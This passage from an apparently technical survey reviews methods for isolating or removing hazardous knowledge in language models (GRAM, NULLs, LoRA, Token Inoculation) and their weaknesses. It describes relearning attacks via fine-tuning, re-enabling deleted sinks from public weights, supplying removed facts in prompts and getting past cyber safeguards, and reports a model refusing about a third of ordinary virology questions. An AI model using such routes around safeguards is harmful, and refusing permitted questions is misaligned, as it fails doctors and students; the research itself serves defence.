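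Entanglement would be the better explanation if the damage to retained knowledge depended mainly on whether other subjects used the same weights as biology, and localization would be if it depended mainly on how many weights biology occupied. The researchers would have to confirm that separate weights produced separate activations, and to account for capacity, because reserving half of a network for biology leaves less room for everything else.

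### Other differences between the models

The models probably also differed in how much biology they knew before unlearning. While SGTM was on, biology articles could update only a small group of parameters, so models with more SGTM training may have learned less biology. Wybitul and colleagues allowed for different starting losses by measuring each rise from the model's own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 represents a larger share of a model's biology knowledge if the model knew less to begin with.

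This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Poorly learned knowledge may be easier to disrupt, which would make the disentangled models look better. But a model that knows little biology might reach the required loss only by getting worse at scientific prose in general, which would make the disentangled models look worse. Matching the models on their initial biology loss would remove this uncertainty.

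Each level of SGTM also had only one pretrained model. The five seeds capture variation between unlearning runs but not between pretraining runs, so the odd result for the 20% model could be an accident of its pretraining run. Several pretraining runs at each level would show whether the result recurs.

It could also reflect the researchers' choice to measure entanglement only at the final layer, when RMU edits layers 5 to 7 of 16. Two subjects may be well separated at the final layer and still share processing in the middle layers, or the reverse. Measuring entanglement at the layers RMU edits would better predict the damage.

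The evidence comes from one subject and one small model size. Biology as a whole is also easier to distinguish from history or geography than dangerous virology is from the virology a vaccine developer needs. Wybitul and colleagues did not test whether SGTM can disentangle knowledge within a single field, or whether unlearning part of that field would then do less damage to the rest.

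## Modules that can be switched on and off

In the main SGTM experiment on Wikipedia, the model was poor at biology even before ablation. Two designs from 2026 are meant to keep the knowledge at full strength while making it detachable. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) proposed NULLs, which gives each source of text, such as one encyclopedia article, its own selection of neurons. In July, Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which gives each dual-use subject its own small module.

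### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds several small MLPs alongside the ordinary one in every layer of a transformer. The ordinary MLP, called the core, is always on. Each small MLP is an auxiliary module for one subject. The combined layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the auxiliary modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets these switches, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns which modules to use for each token.

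A capability profile is the set of capabilities that a deployment should have. A vaccine laboratory's profile might include virology, while the public's might include no dual-use subjects. For each deployment, the developer turns on the modules that match its profile and ablates the rest.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model run and which parts learn.

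| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one random auxiliary module | Every part that runs |
| Text on dual-use subject $i$ | The core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always; the core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

In this table, the core also stands for everything else that all subjects share, such as the attention heads and the embeddings.

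The auxiliary spread, $p_{\text{as}}$, is the probability that a batch of dual-use text updates the shared weights. Anthropic's summary of the research describes the version where this probability is 0, so the shared weights never learn from dual-use text. Roland and colleagues set it to 0.3 for their smallest models and 0.5 for the larger ones, so about half of the virology batches changed the larger models' shared weights.

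### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, which compare a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They measured the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results,

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps. Inverting the curve converts any loss $\ell$ into the number of steps the baseline took to reach it. The compute ratio is

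$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

with both losses taken at the end of training. Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. Its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty expresses much the same thing the other way round, so a ratio of 0.6 is roughly a penalty of 40%.

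The ratio magnifies small differences in loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, a loss 5% above the baseline's gives a ratio of $1.05^{-10}$, or about 0.61. Even a model trained on filtered data can predict much of a virology paper, so the ratio for a removed subject should not be near zero, and it is more useful to compare it with the filtered model's ratio.

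Using this measure on small models, Roland and colleagues found that auxiliary spread improves quality but weakens isolation. As they raised $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for subjects left on and from 0.90 to 0.97 for general text, but it also rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed subjects.

The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, affects whether the core works equally well with and without the modules. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 0, the modules never ran on general text in training, and turning one on lowered the ratio for general text from 0.98 to 0.87. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was 1, a module was always on in training, so the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off. When $p_{\text{cr}}$ was between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module on.

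### DEMix, LoRA and the children's stories

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues had already used separate modules for separate subjects in *DEMix Layers* (2021). They replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight full-sized experts, one for each kind of text, such as legal opinions or medical papers. Each document went to the expert for its domain. The experts shared attention heads and embeddings but had no common MLP like GRAM's core.

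Gururangan and colleagues also tested removing an expert from a model with 125 million parameters per processor. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Without the medical expert, perplexity on medical papers rose from 12.4 to 18.6, compared with 21.9 for a model retrained without medical papers. Across the eight domains, average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5 when the matching expert was removed, compared with 30.6 after retraining without that domain. They warned that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting, since the attention heads and embeddings had learned from every domain.

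With LoRA adapters, a model can learn general knowledge first and dual-use knowledge later. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a form of fine-tuning that freezes a trained model's weight matrices and learns corrections with far fewer parameters. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. A matrix of 1,600 by 6,400 has 10.2 million entries, but a correction of rank 128 needs only $128 \times (1{,}600 + 6{,}400)$, or about 1 million. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone and then fitted one adapter for each dual-use subject. Deleting the adapters restores the model that was never trained on dual-use text, so the removal is necessarily as complete as filtering that text out of the training data.

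The researchers compared these designs on two million synthetic children's stories, labelled with 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, stood in for dual-use subjects. The models had about 26 million parameters. To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table gives average compute ratios over five profiles, one with all four topics removed and four that each kept one of them.

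| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every comparison, using one training run where filtering needed five. When a story began with a strange whirring noise outside a boy's house, GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien if the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields if it was off. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes predictions towards uniform, lost almost all of its effect after fine-tuning, so it had only suppressed the model's knowledge of the topics, not removed it.

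DEMix did badly because each expert had to learn how stories work from its own share of the data, and four of the experts had very little. The comparison put DEMix at a disadvantage, since Gururangan and colleagues had designed it for domains with plenty of text each. But it shows why a core matters for dual-use knowledge, which makes up a small part of any general corpus. The LoRA model scored lower on general stories because its base model received only part of the fixed compute budget, and the adapters used the rest.

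Roland and colleagues also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training data at 20%. Performance on general stories and on kept topics hardly changed. The ratio for removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data, on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized or proprietary code. They processed the general papers the same way as the specialist ones, so a model could not improve on virology just by learning what papers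 look like.

Each module had 49 million parameters, and its MLPs were a tenth as wide as the core's. With a module on, GRAM predicted text on the module's subject about as well as a model trained on general text plus that subject, and with the module off, it did about as badly as a model not trained on the subject. Performance on general text stayed close to the baseline's. Producing the same five profiles by filtering took five times as much training computation.

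The relearning test used 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of the baseline's training data on that subject. The researchers trained on these passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt recovered to near the baseline. This is a limited attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computation would partly restore knowledge of the subject even in a filtered model.

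LoRA did as well as GRAM in this setting, which weakens the case for GRAM's more complicated training. But the setting favoured LoRA, because adapters have limited capacity and 40 million tokens is not much to learn. In a further test at 100 million parameters, the researchers used GRAM's training procedure with LoRA adapters and LoRA's procedure with small MLPs. The results depended mainly on the training procedure and hardly at all on the kind of module.

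### Sixteen configurations from one run

Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ possible profiles. Filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM's advantage over filtering here depends on whether modules trained separately also work together, since GRAM never turns on more than one at a time during training on labelled text.

In Roland and colleagues' experiments, GRAM predicted virology text equally well whether only its virology module was on or all four modules were. But when the researchers added all four LoRA adapters to the base model at once, performance fell in every category, including general text. They do not yet have a clear explanation for the difference.

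A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1 and found that performance on its subject rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text stayed flat. The same method worked for a single LoRA adapter.

### Half-labelled data

All of these results depend on every document having a correct label. To relax this requirement, the researchers hid the labels on half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they turned on every module and trained them all, along with the core, on the unlabelled text.

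With all the dual-use modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for the other two methods. Absorption probably explains GRAM's lower ratio on the removed subjects, as it also gave SGTM its advantage when labels were missing, but Roland and colleagues did not test this directly.

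The 0.60 figure was measured before any fine-tuning. Since all the modules ran on half of the training text, some of the drop might come from general disruption when they were switched off, which an attacker could repair quickly. The high score on general text is evidence against widespread disruption, but a relearning test would settle this. The missing labels were also random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as papers on another topic that contain hazardous methods, and a module that has never received a labelled example of that kind may not absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as a question for future work.

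### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The scaling experiment used models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. At each size, the researchers compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering in the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers did three training runs for each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one each for 2 billion and 5 billion.

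Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. It falls because it compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and the baselines improve faster. The 5-billion-parameter baseline used about 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest one, so even a ratio of 0.5 at that size would correspond to 5,000 times the computation used to train the smallest baseline. The risk of misuse depends on how much help a model could give, so the trend is less reassuring than it looks.

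Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used half a million tokens at every model size. That is about a fifth of the smallest baseline's training data on each dual-use subject and about 0.2% of the largest one's. Roland and colleagues expected some improvement for this reason alone.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better than the trend predicted on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. The researchers traced this to their software. Each training step adds up gradients from many small batches, and in the smaller models this let gradients from general text leak into the modules' updates. They had compensated by sampling dual-use text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they fixed the leak but kept the extra sampling. In a single-run comparison at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio for the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and left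 the ratio for the removed subjects at about 0.7. GRAM may therefore be somewhat better at keeping knowledge than it appeared in the smaller models.

Nobody has tested how instruction tuning or safety training affects the separation. Either might add some of the modules' knowledge to the shared weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

### Memorization sinks

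NULLs grew out of research on verbatim memorization, where a model learns to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried strict gradient masking on children's stories. Repeated stories could update only one set of neurons, and all other stories could update only the rest.

This caused two problems. The general neurons learned more slowly because they got nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons also did more damage the longer training went on, because the general neurons had learned while those neurons were active and had adjusted to their presence, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. GRAM has a possible remedy for each problem. Auxiliary spread lets the core learn from dual-use text, and the modules stay off for most general text.

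As a remedy, Ghosal and colleagues let general neurons learn from every text and gave each repeated text a fixed subset of extra neurons, called sinks, that are off for most other texts. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories in models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Without the sinks, these models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models.

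### Shared and source-specific neurons in NULLs

NULLs applies the same idea to sources. In the main experiment, each MLP had 500 backbone neurons, which were on for every text, and a pool of 8,000 sinks. Each source turned on 100 of the sinks. A random-number generator chose them, using the source's identifier as its starting value, so the program could reproduce each selection without storing it.

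Two sources share some sinks by chance. Each of the first source's 100 sinks has a probability of 100/8,000 of also belonging to the second, so the expected overlap is

$$100 \times \frac{100}{8{,}000} = 1.25.$$

About 28% of article pairs would share no sink neurons in a given layer. But the experiment used roughly six million Wikipedia articles, so each sink neuron belongs to about 75,000 of them, and only the combination of 100 sink neurons identifies an article.

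A fact that appears in only one article collects in that article's sinks, although the training never assigns it there, because the backbone loses it faster between repetitions of the article. When the model trains on the article, both the backbone and the sinks learn the fact. Before the article comes up again, the backbone learns from six million others, which tend to overwrite the fact, while each sink learns from only about 75,000. At the next repetition, the sinks already help predict the fact, so the error is smaller and the backbone has less to learn. Over many repetitions, the fact builds up in the sinks and fades from the backbone.

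When many articles mention the same fact, each article turns on a different set of sinks, but the backbone is on for all of them. The backbone is therefore trained on the fact repeatedly and has little time to forget it in between.

The earlier paper has some direct evidence for this account. Ghosal and colleagues showed a model the same story every 40 steps and tracked the model's loss on it. Under ordinary training, the model went through large cycles of learning and forgetting. With sinks, the cycles were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

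### Removing a Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter NULLs model on seven passes through Wikipedia, treating each article as a source. To test removal, they turned off the target article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar other article. They compared this model with one retrained without the target article.

Their test questions were sentences from the articles with a blank to fill. For each question they computed a truth ratio: the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, with an adjustment for length. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They then sorted the facts into three groups:

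- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear only in the target article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- Inferred facts also appear only in the target article, but the retrained model gets them right, presumably by working them out from related knowledge.

An article on a small French town might be the only source for the name of a nineteenth-century mayor, while a model could easily infer the language of the town's street signs. A method that made the model fail on facts it could infer would remove too much.

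Turning off the sinks sharply lowered truth ratios for unique facts but barely changed them for shared and inferred facts, much as retraining did. Two standard unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, damaged related facts about as fast as they removed the target ones. NULLs also learned about as many article-specific facts as an ordinary transformer of the same size and had about the same average score on four general tests (56.0% against 55.5%).

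When each source had more sinks and the overlap stayed constant, the model learned more about that source, and the knowledge was no harder to remove. Raising the overlap made the model learn less and left slightly more of the knowledge in the backbone. Both results come from experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

In a second experiment with larger sources, the researchers sorted a collection of web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, added the seven Harry Potter books as another cluster, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens. The retrained model used for comparison had only the web text as training data.

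With the Harry Potter sinks on, the model continued the opening sentence of the first book with characters and places from later in the series. With them off, it wrote about a city council meeting. The model without the sinks did about as well as the retrained one on the text of the books and on 200 fill-in questions. An automated search for prompts that make it recite the books was no more successful against it than against the retrained model.

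NULLs also did better on the relearning test. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. The NULLs model without its Harry Potter sinks relearned at about the same rate as the model that had never read the books, while fine-tuning undid negative preference optimization within 10 steps.

These tests leave the sinks' weights in place and merely keep the network from using them. That is enough if the developer controls the model. With public weights, anyone who knew a source's identifier and how the program chooses sinks could turn them on again. A developer can prevent this by setting the sinks' weights to zero, but other sources use the same neurons. In the Wikipedia model, permanently deleting one article would remove 1.25% of every other article's sinks on average. After 55 deletions, the others would have lost about half of theirs:

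$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{8{,}000}\right)^{55} \approx 0.50.$$

GRAM avoids this problem because each of its modules covers one subject and a developer can delete any module before releasing the weights.

### Domains and sources

GRAM divides knowledge by domain, such as virology, and researchers have tested it with up to 20 topics. NULLs divides knowledge by source, and there can be millions of sources. This suits a publisher or person who wants to remove a single book or page from the model. GRAM could do this only if it had a module for that book or page.

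The mechanism that protects ordinary shared knowledge also protects hazardous knowledge. Suppose that 200 papers describe a technique for making a virus more transmissible. In a NULLs model that treats each paper as a source, the technique is a shared fact that the backbone learns from all 200 papers, so turning off any one paper's sinks leaves it intact. Turning off all 200 sets would probably leave it intact as well, because it recurred too often during training for the backbone to forget it. Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since a fact from one article becomes a shared fact if another site has copied the article.

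A developer could instead define all virology papers as one source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. Facts that appear only in those papers might then end up in the virology sinks. But this relies on long gaps between readings, and a large subject leaves few. In Roland and colleagues' corpus, virology made up 0.25% of the text and each training step used 672 passages, so an average step would include one or two on virology, and the backbone would rarely go long without training on the subject. GRAM can limit this by freezing the shared weights on some or all of the virology batches, which NULLs does not do. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same hazardous subject.

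Developers also have to choose the unit before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution yet for a removal request that doesn't match one of the original sources, or for a prompt that draws on several sources at once. A GRAM developer who discovers a new dangerous subject after training has no module to delete. A virology module holds what a vaccine developer needs as well as what an attacker needs, unless someone can label the two kinds of text separately.

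## Knowledge that can be supplied again and skills that come with general ability

Some risks would remain even if hazardous knowledge could be separated perfectly from the rest. Suppose a developer confined every hazardous fact about viruses to one module, with nothing else in it, and deleted the module. The remaining model could still read a hazardous paper if a user put one in the prompt. It might also infer some of the missing facts from the biology it had kept. If attackers value a model for its programming skill, deleting facts may hardly affect its usefulness to them.

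### Putting the facts back in the prompt

A model's predictions depend on its weights and on the text in its prompt, and deleting knowledge changes only the weights. If someone supplies the removed knowledge in the prompt, the model behaves as if it had never lost that knowledge, which Shumailov et al. (2024) called "ununlearning". They argued that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model writes, so developers would still have to filter content.

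O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the models they had trained without text on biological threats. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had it write multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version of the test gave the tested models only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model, so filtering had not removed their ability to use such material.

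Adding circuit breaking made filtered models less likely to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer, probably because circuit breaking scrambles activations on a hazardous subject wherever the facts come from. But no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning on hazardous papers with the open-book test.

Finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than carrying out a procedure from a paper, so the test does not show how much practical help a filtered model could give. The user also needs the right text. Supplying knowledge in the prompt therefore weakens filtering most when the material is easy to find, especially if the model can search the web itself.

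### Inferring facts from what remains

A model may be able to infer a fact without the missing text that states it. Treutlein et al. (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, although no fine-tuning document named the city. They also found such inference unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

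Two experiments described earlier had similar results. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral proteins still got better at predicting viral mutations as they got larger, and a model that had never read a particular Wikipedia article could still supply some of the facts in it.

These findings support Barez and colleagues' objection that a model may rebuild knowledge a developer has removed, using the same circuits it uses to combine evidence and solve legitimate problems. Deleting those circuits would make the model much less useful. If they are kept, a capable enough model could recover whatever its remaining knowledge implies, and removal would then work only on models too weak to do this.

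The objection is weaker for facts that do not follow from general knowledge. If somebody had to run an experiment to learn which of a hundred candidate compounds works, reasoning may narrow the list but will rarely identify the answer. Long reconstructions also give errors a chance to accumulate. If a model needs ten independent inferences and gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

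$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If a model gets each inference right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.90. Removing knowledge would therefore give less protection as models improved, and less still if the user could check the intermediate results.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several. They suggest that collecting the data to reverse it by fine-tuning could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, but add that researchers do not yet understand how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effectiveness. This cost offers less reassurance if a model can infer the missing facts without being fine-tuned on them.

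These experiments do not show how much hazardous knowledge a strong model can derive. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small models without instruction tuning, and Treutlein et al. tested inference without written reasoning. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, would be a harder test. Researchers could withhold a set of facts from such a model's training data and compare how many it recovers with and without time to reason. They would have to confirm that the facts were absent from the whole corpus, which is difficult at the scale of a leading model.

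### How Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking

Attacking a computer system takes skill at least as much as facts. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable in cybersecurity for general release. The company set up Project Glasswing, with partners including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to help secure critical software (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's system card, the model can find previously unknown vulnerabilities with little human guidance and can often write working programs that exploit them.

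Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software, and that this ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026). In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, the model took full control of program execution in ten fully patched targets. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, caused a single, less serious crash.

The explanation is plausible, since attackers and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills. But it is a company's account of its own training, and it doesn't establish how much security knowledge contributed. A model with no targeted security training has probably still seen a lot of security text during pretraining. Better reasoning may have helped Mythos Preview use that material, in which case filtering it out might have weakened the skill. Or general ability might have been enough with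 very little security text. Training two otherwise identical models, one of them without security text, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and notes that an attacker needs both. It concluded from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

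If exploit development were a separate skill, a developer might remove it and leave defenders with a model that still finds flaws. One of Anthropic's tests seems to support the idea that it is separate. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147 but could hardly ever turn one into a working exploit, with some of the browser's defences absent. Mythos Preview, given the same crashes, did so reliably.

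However, this pattern may arise because exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it, so a model of middling ability can do only the easier task. This explanation doesn't require separate machinery for the two skills. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports it, because general improvements were enough to produce both. Defenders also write exploits, for example to find out how serious a flaw is.

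### Did Anthropic selectively reduce cyber skills in Opus 4.7?

Later in April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Anthropic said the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The announcement did not describe the method or how much difference it made.

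The table gives scores from the system card, as the blogger Zvi reported them in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Cybench is a set of security puzzles, and CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a short description.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
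| Firefox 147, partial control only | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |

Opus 4.7 scored well below Mythos Preview on CyberGym and the full Firefox exploit, but this does not show that Anthropic selectively reduced its cyber skills. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable, and a weaker model should do worse at hacking anyway. Let $f(g)$ be the cyber score $s$ that one would expect from a model with general ability $g$ and no special treatment, and let $\delta$ be the number of points that selective reduction took away from Opus 4.7. If Mythos Preview had no such treatment, the gap between them is

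$$s_{\text{Mythos}} - s_{4.7} = \big[f(g_{\text{Mythos}}) - f(g_{4.7})\big] + \delta.$$

The bracket is positive whenever Mythos Preview is the more capable model, so the whole gap could exist with $\delta = 0$.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 is more informative because general ability rose between the two. Anthropic reported a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, and The Decoder noted a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. If these gains would normally have raised the CyberGym score too, a flat score is weak evidence that the reduction had some effect. For example, if the expected gain was 4 points and the score fell by 1, $\delta$ would be 5.

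On the Firefox test, by contrast, Opus 4.7 got at least partial control in 46.4% of attempts, nearly twice the 23.6% for Opus 4.6. Cybench provides little evidence because both models scored close to the maximum. The CyberGym scores also depend on how Anthropic runs the test. Its card for Mythos Preview listed Opus 4.6 at 67%, 7 points lower than the figure in the table, so a 1-point change between two models is small by comparison.

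A direct test would be to train two copies of Opus 4.7, one with the reduction and one without, and compare their cyber and coding scores. If the reduction lowered only the cyber scores, a relearning test could show whether the training had removed the skill or suppressed it.

Anthropic's later system cards also link cyber skill to general ability. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, but this comparison also cannot show whether cyber skill was selectively reduced. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, for cyber tasks and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains". Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reported that the model came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on two exploit-writing benchmarks when given two hours, but fell behind when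 given six. If cyber skill keeps improving with general ability, developers will face the same problem with each stronger model, whether or not they train for cyber tasks.

### One model under different safeguards

Developers can also leave the skill in place and control who uses it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained probes to monitor three kinds of request. Prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, have almost no legitimate purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as exploit development, have some legitimate purposes. Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are often legitimate. Anthropic blocked none of these requests from its vetted partners, because it wanted them to use the model for defence. For Opus 4.7, it blocked prohibited and high-risk dual uses by default, but security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

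These categories distinguish between uses of a skill, so the network does not have to keep the underlying skills separate. Looking for a flaw and exploiting it may depend on much the same circuits, but a classifier can still permit requests for the first and block requests for the second. It will make mistakes when the wording of a request does not reveal its purpose.

Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, followed in June 2026. The two differ in their safeguards, as the 5.1 versions do. In their shared system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". On October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers, which let security teams apply for different levels of access to its most capable models with fewer blocking classifiers.

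### Token Inoculation

Safeguards can also be trained into the model. In July 2026, *Mark, Don't Erase* introduced Token Inoculation, in which the model keeps its hazardous knowledge but learns to use it only after a special marker token. The company running the model controls the marker and never inserts it for public users.

The researchers, at NAVER AI Lab, started with finished assistant models and trained them in two stages:

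1. They continued pretraining on 5,000 WMDP biology papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents, and placed the marker before each hazardous sentence in the biology papers.
2. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before each answer. For 500 of the same questions, they also included a version without the marker, in which the model refuses.

To decide which sentences were hazardous, they compared two groups of sentences, one with keywords about manipulating organisms and one with clinical keywords. They converted each sentence $s$ into a vector $e_s$ and computed

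$$\text{hazard}(s) = \cos\big(e_s,\; \mu_{\text{manipulation}} - \mu_{\text{clinical}}\big),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average vector of one group. A sentence scoring above 0.15 received the marker, as about 40% of the sentences in the biology papers did. The loss left out the marker's own positions, so the model never learned to write it.

Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to decline hazardous questions but does not require it to distinguish them closely from harmless ones. Token Inoculation also trains it to predict the hazardous answer. The researchers argue that this lets the model base its refusal on the answer it would otherwise give. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions after refusal training alone and 33 after Token Inoculation.

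The researchers asked the same model to write full answers, and the table shows the results. Other language models judged whether each answer to a WMDP question contained actionable details, such as procedures or quantities.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions with actionable answers | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
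| Original assistant | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |

Token Inoculation kept more useful virology than the other methods, but refusal training alone was slightly safer. With Token Inoculation, the model still refused almost a third of ordinary virology questions, which would be a serious nuisance for a doctor or a student. RMU made the model answer most hazardous questions incorrectly, but some of the wrong answers contained details that could help an attacker, so scoring unlearning by correct answers can understate the remaining risk.

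The trade-off was less favourable in some other models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 93% of its original score on three multiple-choice MMLU measures (biology, virology and subjects outside science), but Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, each kept about 78%. The boundary also depends on a keyword-based score, and to move it for a particular customer, a developer would have to mark the text and train the model again.

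A model can learn to produce a behaviour whenever it sees a fixed pattern that accompanied that behaviour in training, so the fine-tuning alone might have produced the effect. The researchers tested this by leaving the hazardous sentences unmarked in the first stage. On a combined measure of safety and retained virology, which runs from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.70 without the marking and 0.83 with it. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the marking helped.

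Putting the marker in a question does not unlock the hazardous answers, because training placed it at the start of the answer, where only the company can write. When the researchers tried this, the model refused slightly more often. The protection assumes that only the company has the weights. The hazardous answers are still in the network, so the researchers exclude attackers who have the weights from their threat model.

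### What access control and separation protect against

Access control includes classifiers, identity checks and trained refusals, with Token Inoculation as a variant. Separation here means filtering the knowledge out of the training data or deleting the parameters that hold it. The table compares the two approaches, assuming separation works as intended.

| Situation | Access control | Separation |
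|---|---|---|
| A public user asks for a hazardous fact | Protects if the safeguards recognize the request | Protects unless the model can infer the fact |
| An attacker gets past the safeguards | Fails | Still protects |
| A user supplies hazardous text in the prompt | A classifier can block the request | Does not protect |
| An attacker obtains the weights | Fails | Protects until the attacker retrains the model |
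| A user misuses a skill that honest programmers need | Can block particular uses | Would also damage the honest uses |
| A vetted user turns out to be malicious | Depends on monitoring | Does not protect if that user has the complete model |

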